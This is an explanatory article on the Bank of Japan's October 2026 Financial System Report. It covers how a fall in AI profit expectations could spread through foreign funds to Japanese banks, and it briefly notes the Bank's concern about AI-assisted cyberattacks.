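# The Bank of Japan's October 2026 warning on an AI market shock and cyberattacks

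## What the Bank of Japan said, and the background

On 23 October 2026 the Bank of Japan published its half-yearly assessment of the country's financial system, *金融システムレポート（2026年10月号）* (2026), titled the Financial System Report in English. *日銀「金融システムは安定」、株価など3指標が過熱示す「赤」 AI投資の調整も試算* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese-language article in the online newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported that the Bank judged the system to be "maintaining stability on the whole", with companies asking for more credit and banks willing to supply it.

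The Bank added two warnings. One is about artificial intelligence (AI), where investors have financed heavy spending because they expect large profits. If those expectations fall, foreign investment funds could rearrange their portfolios, worsen the market shock and spread it to Japan, according to EconoTimes' *BOJ Reports ¥126 Trillion in Japanese Banks’ Loans and Investments* (2026). The shock would reach Japanese banks through the shares and bonds they own and through their loans to such funds.

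The Bank also warned of growing cyber threats to the financial system. AI models can help attackers find software flaws and plan break-ins faster. In May 2026, the Bank had already joined the Financial Services Agency (FSA), Japan's main bank supervisor, in asking financial firms to respond to this change, according to *金融機関は AI 攻撃を AI で防げるのか* (柏村, 2026), written for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute.

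The market warning describes what could happen if AI profits disappoint, but the Bank did not predict that they would. In its simulation of such a disappointment, bank capital stayed above the regulatory requirement. Much of the report deals with ordinary banking, including home loans that run for more than 35 years, which now make up over half of new mortgages at regional banks, and deposits that customers may move when another bank offers a better rate. The Bank also worries that, over the longer run, a shrinking population will borrow less and reduce banks' earnings. But the uncertainties it said "remain high" were the Middle East, the profitability and financing of AI investment, and the behaviour of foreign funds.

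### What the report is for, and what the Bank can require

The Bank publishes the report each April and October. On its *BOJ Reports & Research Papers* page, it gives two objectives for the report, which are to analyse and assess the stability of the financial system, and to help the Bank communicate with the parties concerned so that the system stays stable. Those parties include banks, which the Bank has directly advised in successive editions to watch particular risks. The Bank's policymakers use the findings too. Kihara reported for Reuters in October 2025 that the Bank bases monetary policy mainly on the economy and prices, but also considers what it finds about financial imbalances, such as asset bubbles or excessive credit growth.

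The Bank cannot order banks to act on its warnings. Article 1 of the *Bank of Japan Act* (1997), as published by Japanese Law Translation, makes financial stability part of its purpose by requiring it to ensure the smooth settlement of funds between financial institutions. But the FSA supervises banks. According to Legal 500's *Banking & Finance*, the FSA grants banking licences, can order a bank to improve its business or suspend its operations, and can revoke its licence. The Bank has no such regulatory power and examines banks by agreement with them, according to Practical Law's *Banking Regulation in Japan* (2025). Its examiners review a bank's operations and assets, and the Bank "encourages" improvement where they find a weakness, according to Legal 500.

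If the Bank concluded that a lender had put too much money into foreign funds, it could raise the matter in an examination, take it up with the FSA or publish its concern in general terms. Only the FSA could order the lender to cut back.

In practice the two authorities have come to work together more closely. In October 2020 policy groups of the Liberal Democratic Party proposed integrating the FSA's inspections with the Bank's examinations. The authorities responded by setting up a task force the next month, a joint coordinating group in December and a Financial Monitoring Council in June 2021, according to an FSA chronology (2023). Over the same period they began a joint exercise, outlined in the FSA's *Supervisory Simultaneous Stress Testing Based on Common Scenarios* (2020), which tests banks against the same imagined downturn so that supervisors can compare the results. The simulation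 in the Financial System Report is a separate exercise that the Bank runs itself.

The FSA was already monitoring banks' business with overseas funds before the Bank's October warning on funds. The FSA's *Report on the Monitoring and Analysis of Deposit-Taking Financial Institutions* (2026), published in July, covers a year of supervision and includes a section on loans to and investment in overseas funds, which the major banks have focused on in recent years.

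### Funds, spreads and bank capital

Hyperscalers are very large technology companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, that build and run data centres around the world. They used to pay for data centres with their own cash. More recently they have also issued bonds and signed long leases on data centres that other firms own. Foreign funds have supplied a growing share of what the companies' own money does not cover.

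Those funds are among the nonbank financial intermediaries (NBFIs), or nonbanks, which are financial institutions that invest or lend without taking deposits. Hedge funds trade in many markets, often with borrowed money. Private equity funds buy whole companies or large stakes in them. Private credit funds lend directly to companies, outside banks and public bond markets. Private loans are seldom traded, so they have no daily market price, and investors rely largely on the fund manager's estimate of their value.

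*BOJ warns of financial system risks from investment fund activity* (Kihara, 2026) reported a speech in which Kazushige Kamiyama, an executive director of the Bank, said nonbanks held 30% of financial assets in Japan and 50% worldwide. Japan's lower share gives it only limited protection, because foreign funds also trade in Tokyo and borrow from Japanese banks.

The Bank writes that funds can amplify a shock, meaning that they can be forced to sell assets when prices are already falling. A fund with ¥20 billion of its own money and ¥80 billion of borrowed money holds ¥100 billion of assets, five times its own money. If the assets lose a tenth of their value, the fund has ¥90 billion of assets and still owes ¥80 billion. Its own money has halved to ¥10 billion, and its assets are now nine times that amount. To get back to five times, it must sell ¥40 billion of assets. It will tend to sell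 whatever it can find a buyer for, which may well be Japanese shares or government bonds that have little to do with the original loss. Funds that do not borrow can also be forced to sell when their investors ask for their money back.

A credit spread is the extra yield a borrower pays over a safe government bond, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a government bond yields 4% and a company's bond of the same length yields 6%, the spread is 200 basis points. When investors grow nervous, spreads widen and the prices of existing company bonds fall, so their holders lose money on paper even if every borrower keeps paying.

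Whether a bank can bear such losses depends on its capital, which is broadly the money its owners have put in and the profits it has kept. The capital ratio is the bank's loss-absorbing capital as a percentage of its assets, with each asset weighted by its risk, so a loan to a weak company counts for more than a government bond. A bank with ¥10 trillion of capital and ¥100 trillion of weighted assets has a ratio of 10%, and a loss of ¥2 trillion would reduce it to about 8%.

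The Bank reports its results for three groups of lenders. Internationally active banks, among them the three largest banking groups, follow international capital rules. Their ratio uses common equity Tier 1 (CET1), the highest-quality capital. 春夏冬 gives the minimum as 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5%. Domestic banks are the other commercial banks, many of them regional, and must hold 4% under a separate Japanese measure called core capital. Shinkin banks, cooperative lenders that serve small firms and households in one area, also follow the domestic rules.

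The two measures define capital differently, so a ratio of 9% at an internationally active bank is not quite equivalent to 9% at a regional one. Internationally active banks, unlike regional ones, must count changes in the value of the securities they hold towards their regulatory capital, so a simultaneous fall in shares and bonds lowers their ratio even if they sell nothing.

### How the warning grew

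The Bank's overall assessment has hardly changed. In October 2025 it judged the financial system stable overall, and investingLive's *Japan's financial system has overall been maintaining stability, says BOJ* (2025) noted that the assessment had not changed since April of that year. The Bank used nearly the same phrase in the April and October 2026 editions. Any change in its thinking would appear in the risks it lists and the scenarios it simulates.

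The Bank of Japan was interested in investment funds before it turned to AI. Its April 2025 report included an exploratory scenario on these funds, and Konaka, Maruyama and Nakamura (2025) later set out the method in *Exploratory Scenario Analysis Considering the Growing Presence of Domestic and Foreign Investment*. Other central banks were adding nonbanks to their stress tests at about the same time.

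In October 2025 the Bank saw early signs of overheating in Japanese shares. The Nikkei index had risen nearly 24% since January and had just closed at a record. The Bank feared then that American trade policy could set off a sharp correction and hurt banks that own shares. It was also uneasy about foreign hedge funds that had borrowed more to trade Japanese government bonds. Kihara recalled that yields on the longest-dated bonds had jumped in April and May 2025, when hedge funds sold in response to political talk of large public spending. Inoue, in *BOJ's FSR Remains Alert To Broad Risks*, quoted the uncertainties at the head of the Bank's warning, which included economic policies in each jurisdiction, geopolitical risks and global financial markets, but not AI.

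By April 2026, the Bank had added AI to its simulation, testing banks against a combined shock of geopolitical trouble, higher oil prices, weaker expectations for AI and rising interest rates, according to a note from the American bank BNY in FXStreet's *Japan*. But AI was not yet a leading concern in its own right. The risks that BNY singled out from the report for close monitoring were the Middle East, policy changes abroad and weaknesses among nonbanks.

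The April edition warned more directly about funds. Yamazaki reported for Reuters that some private credit funds in the United States were facing heavy withdrawal requests from investors worried about transparency, valuations and possible disruption from AI. Foreign funds accounted for only about 9% of the major Japanese banks' overseas lending, which limited the direct danger, but the Bank warned that stress among nonbanks "could more easily spill over to banking sectors across multiple jurisdictions". Kamiyama said in the May 2026 speech that a sudden shift by global hedge funds could make bond and stock prices swing more sharply, and that as Japanese institutions lent more to foreign funds, an outside shock might reach domestic markets immediately. According to Kihara, Kamiyama also called for closer cooperation between central banks and supervisors in different countries.

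The October 2026 report combined these lines of work. The Bank refined its assumption about falling AI expectations and also assumed that nonbanks in Japan and abroad would worsen the shock by shifting their holdings. It also moved the profitability and financing of AI investment into its short list of areas of high uncertainty, alongside the Middle East and foreign nonbanks.

The Bank of Japan may have added the channel to its simulation because the danger has grown or because its staff have learned to model it, and the work from April 2025 suggests that the second reason played some part. AI's new place in the list of uncertainties is better evidence that the bank changed its mind, since it required no new model.

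The Bank's concern about AI and cyberattacks also became more public during 2026. *金融システムに対する AI の脅威* (柏村, 2026) reports that on 24 April, three days after that month's report, the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the Bank's governor, the largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange and described AI-driven attacks as a crisis already at hand. The joint request to financial firms followed in May. At an International Monetary Fund seminar a month after the October report, Kamiyama urged policymakers to strengthen their defences as new forms of digital money and financial infrastructure bring new risks, according to *Bank of Japan calls on policy makers to create ‘anchor of trust’* (2026) in The News International.

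### The setting in autumn 2026

In the months before the report, war in Iran disrupted energy markets and drove up oil prices. Japanese companies found other suppliers and avoided a large breakdown in supply chains, but higher energy and material costs cut into profits, especially at smaller firms. AI spending also added to inflation. In the summer, the Bank argued that the investment boom would probably raise prices in the short term by more than productivity gains would lower them, according to The Standard's *BOJ says global AI demand could have sticky inflationary effect* (2026). The Bank raised interest rates in June and again in September, continuing its return from decades of experimental policy, which Bingler, Durrani and Poggi (2026) call "one of the most consequential monetary policy transitions in modern history". Higher rates helped banks earn more on their loans but reduced the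 value of the bonds they already held, especially at regional lenders. On 5 October, less than three weeks before the report, Deputy Governor Shinichi Uchida said the global AI boom may have worked against the Bank's tightening by lifting demand and asset prices and so easing financial conditions, as reported in The Straits Times' *Bank of Japan says AI boom may have eased financial conditions* (2026). Uchida added that companies' bond issues were pushing up long-term rates, according to Dunya News' *BOJ says AI boom may have eased financial conditions* (2026), and that markets could correct if the expected profits failed to appear.

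## Market indicators: are AI-linked shares overheated?

A fall in AI expectations would do more damage if share prices had already risen well beyond what companies' earnings could justify. The Bank measures this for Japan in two ways. In October 2026, Japanese shares were unusually far above their trend, but their prices looked ordinary relative to expected profits. AI explains much of the difference, because demand for AI equipment had raised the profit forecasts.

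### How the heat map works

The Bank's Financial Activity Indexes are 14 indicators of lending, investment, property and share prices. The Bank compares each indicator with its own trend and shows the results in a heat map. An indicator is red above an upper threshold, blue below a lower one, and green in between.

The Bank has used a statistical filter to draw a smooth trend line through series such as total credit as a share of GDP. The filter is one-sided, meaning that the trend for any quarter depends only on figures up to that quarter. For its survey of banks' lending attitudes, the Bank has used the long-run average as the trend instead.

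The thresholds depend on how far an indicator usually deviates from its trend. The Bank squares the past deviations, averages the squares and takes the square root. Suppose an indicator deviated by +1, −7, +5 and −5 points in four past quarters. The squares are 1, 49, 25 and 25, their average is 25, and the square root is 5, so the thresholds are 5 points above and below the trend. The indicator is red at 6 points above the trend, green at 4 points above and blue at 6 points below.

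A red reading means that an indicator is high compared with its own past, which does not necessarily mean that shares cost more than they are worth. A long boom also raises the trend. If Japanese shares stayed at their September 2026 level for several years, the trend would catch up and the indicator would return to green without any fall in prices.

### October 2026: three red indicators, all about shares

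The October report mostly uses information available by the end of September. It showed 11 green indicators and three red ones, according to 春夏冬, and all three red ones concern shares.

| Area | Indicators | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lending and money | Banks' lending attitudes; growth of the money supply | Green |
| Stock market positions | Equity share of institutional investors' securities holdings; margin buying relative to margin selling | Both red |
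| Private sector as a whole | Investment relative to GDP; total credit relative to GDP | Green |
| Households | Investment relative to disposable income; loans relative to GDP | Green |
| Companies | Business investment relative to GDP; credit relative to GDP | Green |
| Property | Real estate firms' investment relative to GDP; real estate loans relative to GDP | Green |
| Asset prices | Share prices; land prices relative to GDP | Share prices red, land prices green |

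A year earlier, share prices had been the only red indicator, as Kihara reported. By April 2026, the equity share of institutional investors' holdings was also red. In October, the margin indicator was red for the first time since mid-2024.

The three indicators are not independent. An insurer with ¥40 billion of shares and ¥60 billion of bonds has 40% of its portfolio in shares. If share prices rise by half, that figure becomes 50% without the insurer buying anything, and it rises further if bond prices fall, as they did in Japan when interest rates rose. The equity-share indicator may therefore repeat much of what the share-price indicator shows. It still matters for the size of the losses, because the same percentage fall in share prices would now cost the insurer more.

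The margin indicator compares margin buying with margin selling. A margin buyer borrows money to buy shares. A margin seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. When prices fall, brokers ask margin buyers for more cash, and those who cannot pay have to sell. Margin sellers are likely to buy shares back to take their profit, which supports the price. When margin buying is high relative to margin selling, the market has many investors who could be forced to sell and few margin sellers who are likely to buy.

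South Korea had an episode of this kind in the summer of 2026. Hopes for AI had concentrated the market's gains in a few semiconductor companies, whose shares fell sharply from June and dragged down the main index. Individual investors had borrowed record amounts to buy shares, and the mass unwinding of those positions made the swings larger, according to a Bank of Korea report covered by 홍 (2026), in *[통화신용보고서] 반도체주 쏠림에 주가 변동성 ↑⋯"시장 복원력 키워야*. Exchange-traded funds that use borrowing to multiply the market's moves added to the swings, as did foreign investors who sold to bring their Korean holdings back to their intended size. By September much of the borrowed money had left the market and prices had calmed. Japan's AI-linked companies are spread over more industries than Korea's, so one piece of bad news about memory chips should matter less in Tokyo. But a red margin indicator ought to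 make investors think about the same sequence of concentrated gains, borrowed buying and forced selling.

Politics as well as AI drove up Japanese shares. After Sanae Takaichi became leader of the governing party in October 2025, and then prime minister, investors expected more public spending and continued loose monetary policy. The Nikkei index reached a record close of 54,720.66 on 3 February 2026, according to *「高市トレード」による日本株への資金流入* (2026) by Shinkin Central Bank's research institute (SCBRI). Foreign investors' net purchases supported the rise, while some Japanese individuals sold to take profits or reduce risk. Foreign investors may sell quickly if AI disappoints. The Bank of Japan found that hedge funds that invest in shares worldwide have raised the proportion of AI-linked stocks in their portfolios. A loss on American technology shares could therefore lead these funds to sell in Tokyo.

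### The comparison with the 1980s

The Bank also combines the 14 indicators into one number, the "financial gap". A positive gap means overall financial activity is above trend. 春夏冬 reports that the gap was positive in October 2026 and had widened somewhat, mainly because of prices. Most of the other indicators were close to trend, which limited how much the three red ones could raise the total.

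On this basis the Bank said that conditions did not resemble the bubble of the late 1980s, when many of the indicators were red. Credit and land prices rose together with shares then, and when prices collapsed, banks held loans across the economy that borrowers could not repay. In 2026 the credit indicators are green. A fall in shares would hurt the investors who own them, including banks, but Japanese companies and households have not borrowed in anything like the way they did in the late 1980s.

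Property looks like the least settled part of this comparison. Nationally, prices have stayed roughly in line with rents, but they are rising faster in the three largest metropolitan areas, above all around Tokyo. The extra return investors earn on Tokyo commercial property over interest rates has been shrinking. National indicators can miss a local boom. In April to September 2025, new condominiums in the Tokyo area cost 20.4% more than a year before, according to figures Kihara cited, yet every property indicator was green in the report published that October.

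### What the heat map has missed and falsely flagged

The Bank's staff designed the heat map around the overheating of the late 1980s. Ito, Kitamura and colleagues (2014), in *New Financial Activity Indexes*, sorted the candidate indicators into 14 categories and kept the most useful one in each. They judged each indicator by whether it would have detected that overheating and how well it limited statistical errors in forecasting. Lowering an early-warning system's threshold reduces missed crises but increases false alarms.

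This weakens the Bank's reassurance. The staff picked indicators that had turned red in one domestic bubble, so the heat map is good at detecting another bubble of that type. A mostly green chart is fair evidence that Japan is not repeating the 1980s, but much poorer evidence about the risk of a shock that begins with American technology companies, whose shares and debts the 14 indicators do not measure.

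Bank researchers Hirano, Hogen and Sudo (2021), in *Predictive power of the Financial Activity Indexes*, built equivalents of the Bank's indicators for 17 countries and tested whether they had predicted banking crises. Total credit relative to GDP did reasonably well. But the indicators did not necessarily predict much when a crisis came without domestic overheating, the kind of crisis the AI warning describes. The researchers also found that a banking crisis became more likely when total credit stayed red for a long time or turned red together with other indicators. In October 2026 total credit was green. Share prices had been red for at least a year, and by October other indicators were red too, but that finding concerns credit and may not apply to shares.

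The heat map has given false alarms too. In April 2019, real estate loans relative to GDP turned red for the first time since the end of 1990. MNI, a financial news service, reported this under a headline that included "no overheating", and later reported that the indicator was still red in the heat map's next edition. No property-led banking crisis followed, and by October 2026 the indicator was green.

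Signals can also come late. In early 2017 one stock market indicator was blue because prices had fallen through mid-2016, although shares had been rising again since the autumn. Other signals come long before any fall. The indicator for share prices was already red in October 2025, and an investor who sold then would have missed the climb to the February record. A red indicator is little help in predicting whether or when a correction will come.

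### Why the price-earnings ratio looks normal

The price-earnings ratio avoids some of these problems because it compares prices with profits instead of past prices. It divides the share price by the company's profit per share, and the Bank uses the profit that forecasters expect. A share that costs ¥3,000 and is expected to earn ¥200 a year has a ratio of 15.

At the end of September 2026, the ratio of Japanese share prices to forecast profits per share was close to its average since about 2008, according to 春夏冬. Prices had risen a great deal, but so had forecast profits. This is a serious argument against calling the market a bubble, because if investors had been bidding up shares on enthusiasm alone, prices would have risen faster than the forecasts.

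That argument depends on the forecasts being right, though. The Bank found that the rise in Japanese shares had been led by better profit forecasts for the industries that gain most from AI demand, including electronics, precision equipment, non-ferrous metals and machinery. The non-ferrous metals group includes makers of the electrical and fibre-optic cable that data centres need. The Bank reasoned that Japanese shares, too, could come under pressure if the hyperscalers' revenues do not grow enough to justify their huge investment.

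The profits are real. In March 2026 Deputy Governor Ryozo Himino said that AI spending was helping Japanese exporters and their subcontractors across the country, and that the benefits were broader than expected (investingLive, *BOJ's Himino*, 2026). A Bank of Japan speech republished by the BIS, an organisation of central banks, also credited global AI demand with lifting the economy after the American tariffs of 2025. Yet in April 2026 the Bank expected Japan's economy to grow by only 0.5% in the fiscal year. With so little growth at home, companies need foreign customers to meet rising profit forecasts, although inflation and a weak yen also increase profits in yen.

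A cable maker earns money when a data centre is built, whether or not the owner ever profits from it. Strong earnings at Japanese suppliers are therefore evidence that hyperscalers are spending, but not that the spending will be profitable. If it isn't, orders will shrink and the suppliers' earnings forecasts will fall.

A share with a normal price-to-earnings ratio can still fall quickly if forecast earnings drop. In a hypothetical example, a share costs 100 and trades at 15 times forecast earnings of about 6.67. Customers then postpone their data centres, and forecasters cut expected earnings by 20%, to 5.33. If investors still paid 15 times earnings, the share would cost 80. But investors usually pay a lower multiple after a forecast has just proved wrong. If the ratio falls to 12, the share costs 12 times 5.33, or 64.

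The share has lost 36% of its value because earnings and the ratio each fell by a fifth, and the two falls multiply. That is not far from the drop of about 40% in Japanese shares that the Bank assumed in its stress test, so a fall of that size does not require profits to collapse. The ordinary-looking ratio of 15 also understated how expensive the share was. At 100, it was trading at almost 19 times the earnings that turned out to be realistic.

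An index should fall less than its weakest members. If AI-linked companies made up 40% of the market and lost 36%, while all other shares held their value, the index would fall by about 14%. For the market to drop by 40%, shares in companies with no direct interest in AI would also have to fall, either because the economy weakened or because investors sold whatever they could.

### Uchida's argument: demand first, profits later

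Deputy Governor Uchida's speech of 5 October 2026 helps explain how the AI boom can produce both good earnings and a risk of correction. He called the worldwide adoption of AI "a big positive demand shock", according to The Straits Times. Companies are buying chips, buildings and power equipment now, while any gains in productivity take longer.

Uchida tentatively thought that demand had come first, which left a risk of correction "if profits do not follow". If so, the favourable evidence on Japanese earnings comes from early in the boom, when suppliers are busy but nobody yet knows what their customers will earn. Price-earnings ratios at that stage will look healthy whether the boom ends well or badly.

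If long-term interest rates settle at a higher level, AI-linked shares could fall even if profits arrive on schedule, because higher rates reduce what a future profit is worth today. A profit of 100 due in ten years is worth about 82 now at an interest rate of 2%, but about 74 at 3%. The loss is largest for companies whose value depends on profits far in the future, including many AI companies. AI companies' bond issues put upward pressure on long-term rates. Uchida said it was still hard to gauge how AI would affect Japan's natural rate of interest, the rate that neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back.

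## Lending and investment data: how an AI shock could reach Japanese banks

A cable maker gets paid when a data centre is built, but whoever paid for the data centre has to wait for the AI profits. Technology companies no longer carry all of the risk that those profits fall short. Lenders and private funds have taken on part of it, and Japanese banks lend to both data centres and funds.

Japan's major banks have so far lent only modestly to foreign funds, which received about 9% of the banks' overseas lending in the Bank of Japan's April 2026 figures. The banks probably have more to lose on the shares and bonds they own, because foreign funds could push down the prices of those securities by selling their own holdings. Supervisors have measured much of this exposure, but any estimate of the losses in an AI slump is an inference that depends on how funds and their investors would behave.

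### Who pays for the data centres

When a hyperscaler builds with its own cash, its shareholders bear almost all the risk. If revenue disappoints, the share price falls, but the company owes no lender for the construction. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, found that companies have been shifting from cash flows to debt as AI investment has surged.

A hyperscaler's bondholders have a claim on the whole company. If it has a profitable advertising or cloud business, it can repay its bonds even if its AI spending turns out badly, so the bondholders' main worry is that the credit spread will widen and the bonds will fall in price.

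When a hyperscaler leases a data centre instead, another firm builds it, borrows much of the cost and repays the loan from the rent. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion, $800 million of it borrowed, and a hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease. While the hyperscaler pays its rent, the lenders run roughly the same risk as its bondholders. But if the lease ends before the loan does, or allows the tenant to leave early, the lenders depend on the developer finding another tenant. In an AI slump, tenants would be scarce and the building would lose value. If it were worth $600 million, the developer would have lost its $200 million and the lenders would be $200 million short. These lease terms can affect a bank's losses more than the total it has lent.

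Private funds also finance data centres, so a Japanese bank can be exposed to the same building in several ways. It might lend to the developer, lend to a fund that has also lent to the developer, and own bonds issued by the hyperscaler that rents the building. If three departments manage these exposures separately, the bank may not notice that all three depend on the same tenant.

春夏冬 reports that lending to foreign funds and data centres has become a focus for the major banks, partly because these borrowers pay wide spreads. Japan's own private credit market is small because companies can easily borrow from ordinary banks, as Yamazaki reported in April, so banks looking for higher returns have financed global funds instead.

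### ¥126 trillion going out and ¥408 trillion coming in

The Bank tracks the links between Japan and foreign nonbanks in both directions. The yen figures below are the Bank's, as reported by 春夏冬 and EconoTimes, and the growth rates are calculated from them.

| | March 2008 | June 2026 | Increase | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and investments from banks and other institutions in Japan to foreign nonbanks | ¥8 trillion | ¥126 trillion | about 16 times | about 16% |
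| Foreign funds' holdings of Japanese shares and bonds | ¥111 trillion | ¥408 trillion | about 3.7 times | about 7% |

The ¥126 trillion is money that institutions in Japan could lose if foreign nonbanks failed or their assets fell in value. The ¥408 trillion is assets owned by foreign funds, which would bear the losses on them. But if those funds sold in a hurry, every Japanese bank holding the same shares or bonds would lose too. Because the two figures measure different risks, subtracting one from the other makes no sense.

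The weaker yen exaggerates both increases. A dollar cost about ¥100 in March 2008 and has cost about ¥150 or more in recent years, which raises the yen value of any dollar loan. But even if the whole ¥126 trillion were in dollars and a third of it came from the weaker yen, the remaining ¥84 trillion would still be more than ten times the 2008 figure.

It is less certain how much of the growth in foreign holdings came from purchases. The Nikkei index stood at about 12,500 at the end of March 2008, and its record close in February 2026 was more than four times that, so a foreign fund could have bought nothing in that period and still ended up with a much larger Japanese portfolio. The total also includes bonds, which did not rise in the same way, so foreign funds may well have bought more than they sold, but the total is poor evidence of how much more. This hardly affects the danger of a sell-off,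 because funds can sell their holdings whether the growth came from purchases or rising prices.

Neither total measures exposure to AI. The ¥126 trillion covers lending to and investment in foreign nonbanks, whatever they own, and much of it may be unrelated to data centres.

The Bank also sees benefits in these links. In the May 2026 speech, Kamiyama described funds as important suppliers of risk capital, meaning money for ventures that may fail, and said private equity funds had increasingly helped Japanese companies restructure and merge, according to Kihara. Hedgeweek's *BOJ flags growing hedge and private equity fund activity* likewise describes both the funds' growing role in capital formation and the risk. Kamiyama was concerned that the funds could endanger the whole financial system, not only their own investors.

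Overseas investors accounted for 60% of trading in Japanese government bonds, according to an analysis of securities dealers' data in gmt8press' *The Bank of Japan warns that rebalancing by overseas hedge funds* (2026). Many domestic holders keep these bonds for years, so the price on any given day depends on the investors who are trading. If the most active traders all want to sell, there may be few buyers. The Bank warned in April that hedge funds under pressure elsewhere could cut positions around the world and make Japanese bonds harder to trade, according to Hedgeweek's *BOJ warns hedge fund unwinds could transmit global stress*. A regional bank that holds these bonds could then lose money even if it has never financed a data centre.

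### From lower profit expectations to bank losses

The Bank's warning describes a chain of events, and the evidence for some parts of it is much better than for others.

| Step | What supervisors or markets have measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect less profit from AI, and AI-linked assets fall | Spending and outside borrowing have risen | When prices would fall, and how far |
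| Funds lose money | Hedge funds hold a larger proportion of AI-linked shares; private funds finance AI projects | The loss at each fund |
| Investors withdraw money and lenders demand more collateral | Some American credit funds received withdrawal requests above their limits in 2026 | That an AI disappointment would set off withdrawals on a larger scale |
| Funds sell other assets, including Japanese ones | Foreign funds hold ¥408 trillion of Japanese shares and bonds | How much they would sell, and how quickly |
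| Japanese banks lose on securities | Banks' holdings, with their gains and losses so far | The fall in prices |
| Japanese banks lose on loans to funds and data centres | The approximate share of such loans, and the credit grades of overseas borrowers | Defaults, and how much banks would recover |
| Dollars become more expensive to borrow | The length and interest rates of banks' dollar loans | The rise in cost |

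The 2026 withdrawals are the most direct recent evidence about fund investors. The FSA looked at business development companies, American investment vehicles that lend to smaller firms and have attracted more money from individuals. Some allow withdrawals at set times, up to a limit. When requests exceeded the limit, some paid out only part of what investors had asked for. Market participants told the FSA that investors had begun to worry about the quality of the funds' assets after several companies with ties to private credit failed. They also mentioned doubts about the future of software companies, which make up a large share of the funds' borrowers.

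This supports one part of the Bank's argument, because investors did rush to leave funds whose assets they could not easily value. But the cause was different. Some investors feared that AI would succeed and take business from software companies, while the Bank is concerned about AI doing badly. A credit fund that lends to both software companies and data centres could lose money in either case, so a bank cannot assume that AI's success would make its loans to such funds safe.

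Withdrawal limits also make funds less likely to have to sell their loans in a hurry, and some market participants told the FSA that institutional investors had stayed calm for this reason. But investors who cannot withdraw all the money they want may sell listed shares instead. The FSA also noted reports that the pressure had spread to some private equity funds.

Hedge funds that trade with borrowed money have less time, because they face margin calls as soon as prices move against them. An FSA analysis published in June 2026 found that margin payments on derivatives traded directly between institutions jumped when markets were turbulent, but only briefly. Some institutions, however, received a high proportion of their margin from the counterparties whose payments had surged. If one of those counterparties ran out of cash, the loss would fall on a few institutions rather than on the market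 as a whole. The analysis covers ordinary turbulence, and margin calls might not fade as quickly after a long fall in AI shares.

### Shares, bonds and dollars

A market shock would first hit banks through the securities they own, and many smaller lenders already have losses on theirs. According to the FSA, 51 of the 97 regional banks had a net unrealised loss, or paper loss, on their securities at the end of March 2026, as did 359 of the 397 shinkin banks and credit cooperatives. Rising interest rates had pushed down the value of their bonds.

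The major banks had lost money on Japanese bonds too, but their gains on shares were larger. This makes their position more comfortable but also more sensitive to share prices. For example, a bank with ¥3 trillion of unrealised gains on shares and ¥2 trillion of unrealised losses on bonds would have a net gain of ¥1 trillion. If a fall in the stock market halved the gain on shares, the bank would have a net loss of ¥500 billion, even if the value of its bonds didn't change.

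Banks' direct exposure to American shares has also grown. Banks have been selling Japanese shares that they held to strengthen business relationships, while their holdings of foreign shares have risen. The FSA values these holdings at purchase cost, so higher share prices alone would not explain the increase. Shares are still a limited part of banks' securities, and the FSA considers the banks well capitalised on the whole.

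The banks' losses would depend heavily on whether bonds fall together with shares. In many downturns investors move into government bonds, bond prices rise, and a bank's gains on bonds offset some of its losses on shares. This could happen in an AI slump, because technology companies would borrow less and the economy would weaken, both of which tend to lower interest rates. But the Bank worries about a case in which bonds and shares lose value at once, because inflation keeps rates high or hedge funds sell Japanese bonds to cover losses elsewhere. Hedge fund selling helped to drive up yields on the longest-dated Japanese bonds in the spring of 2025.

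Higher interest rates also help banks by increasing the value of deposits that customers are unlikely to move. The FSA found that the major banks' overall position had improved when it counted deposits and loans along with securities. This improvement would be less help to a bank that had to sell bonds during a crisis than to one that could wait.

Dollar funding is a slower problem. Japanese banks collect most of their deposits in yen, so they have to borrow many of the dollars they lend. The Financial Services Agency's *FSA Analytical Notes* (2026) put the average interest rate on the major banks' dollar loans at around 5% in 2025, against a little over 1% on loans in Japan. That gap makes overseas lending look more profitable than it is, because dollars also cost more to borrow. A bank that lends at 5% and borrows at 4% earns a margin of one percentage point. If its funding cost rose by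 three-quarters of a point, it would lose most of that margin even if every borrower kept paying.

The median dollar loan had less than a year left to run, compared with five years for loans in Japan, so a bank can raise its rates or stop lending fairly soon. This protects the individual bank better than the financial system, because a fund that cannot renew its loan has to find the money elsewhere, and if several banks pull back together, it may have to sell assets in a falling market. The median may also be a poor guide to lending for data centres, which often need financing for much longer.

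### How much the major banks have lent

The April figure of about 9% covers lending to foreign funds, including private equity and private credit funds. In October the Bank still described the shares of overseas lending going to foreign funds and data centres as not large.

A hypothetical bank has ¥10 trillion of overseas loans, including ¥900 billion to funds. If funds that owe it ¥90 billion fail and it recovers half, its direct loss is ¥45 billion, or 0.45% of its overseas loans. Losses would have to be far larger for fund lending alone to threaten a large bank.

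The FSA's notes, which give context for the 9%, use loan-by-loan records from eight major banks for December 2025. They cover loans to companies abroad, including the foreign subsidiaries of Japanese companies, but leave out loans made by the banks' foreign subsidiaries. Borrowers in the United States accounted for 36.3% of the total, and financial firms of all kinds for 35.7%.

That second number includes loans to foreign banks and to the Japanese banks' own subsidiaries, as well as to funds. Borrowers with a Japanese parent received 23.2% of all overseas lending, and 49% of that went to financial firms, or about 11% of the total. Subtracting this from the second number leaves roughly 24% for financial firms without a Japanese parent. That 24% still includes foreign banks, so it is a rough upper limit on lending to foreign funds, and the Bank's 9% is well below it.

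The banks placed 97.8% of their overseas lending, by value, in the "normal" credit grade, almost the same share as for their loans in Japan. This is good evidence that borrowers were in decent shape at the end of 2025, but weaker evidence of how they would fare in an AI slump. A credit grade depends on the borrower's condition at the time, and a data centre that would struggle without its tenant can still look healthy while the tenant is paying. Overseas lending rose during 2025, even after adjusting for exchange rates, while the number of borrowers stayed about the same, so lending per borrower increased.

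Japanese banks are exposed to AI through loans to Asian manufacturers as well as through funds. Asian borrowers made up 23.8% of overseas lending, and manufacturers accounted for about 20% of the lending in Asia. Loans to Asian manufacturers were therefore close to 5% of overseas lending, around half the share that the Bank reported for funds. Many of these companies have no link to AI, but others make chips and equipment for data centres, and the Bank expects losses among AI-related manufacturers in Asia if the boom ends. Such a company can default if its orders fall sharply, even if no fund sells assets.

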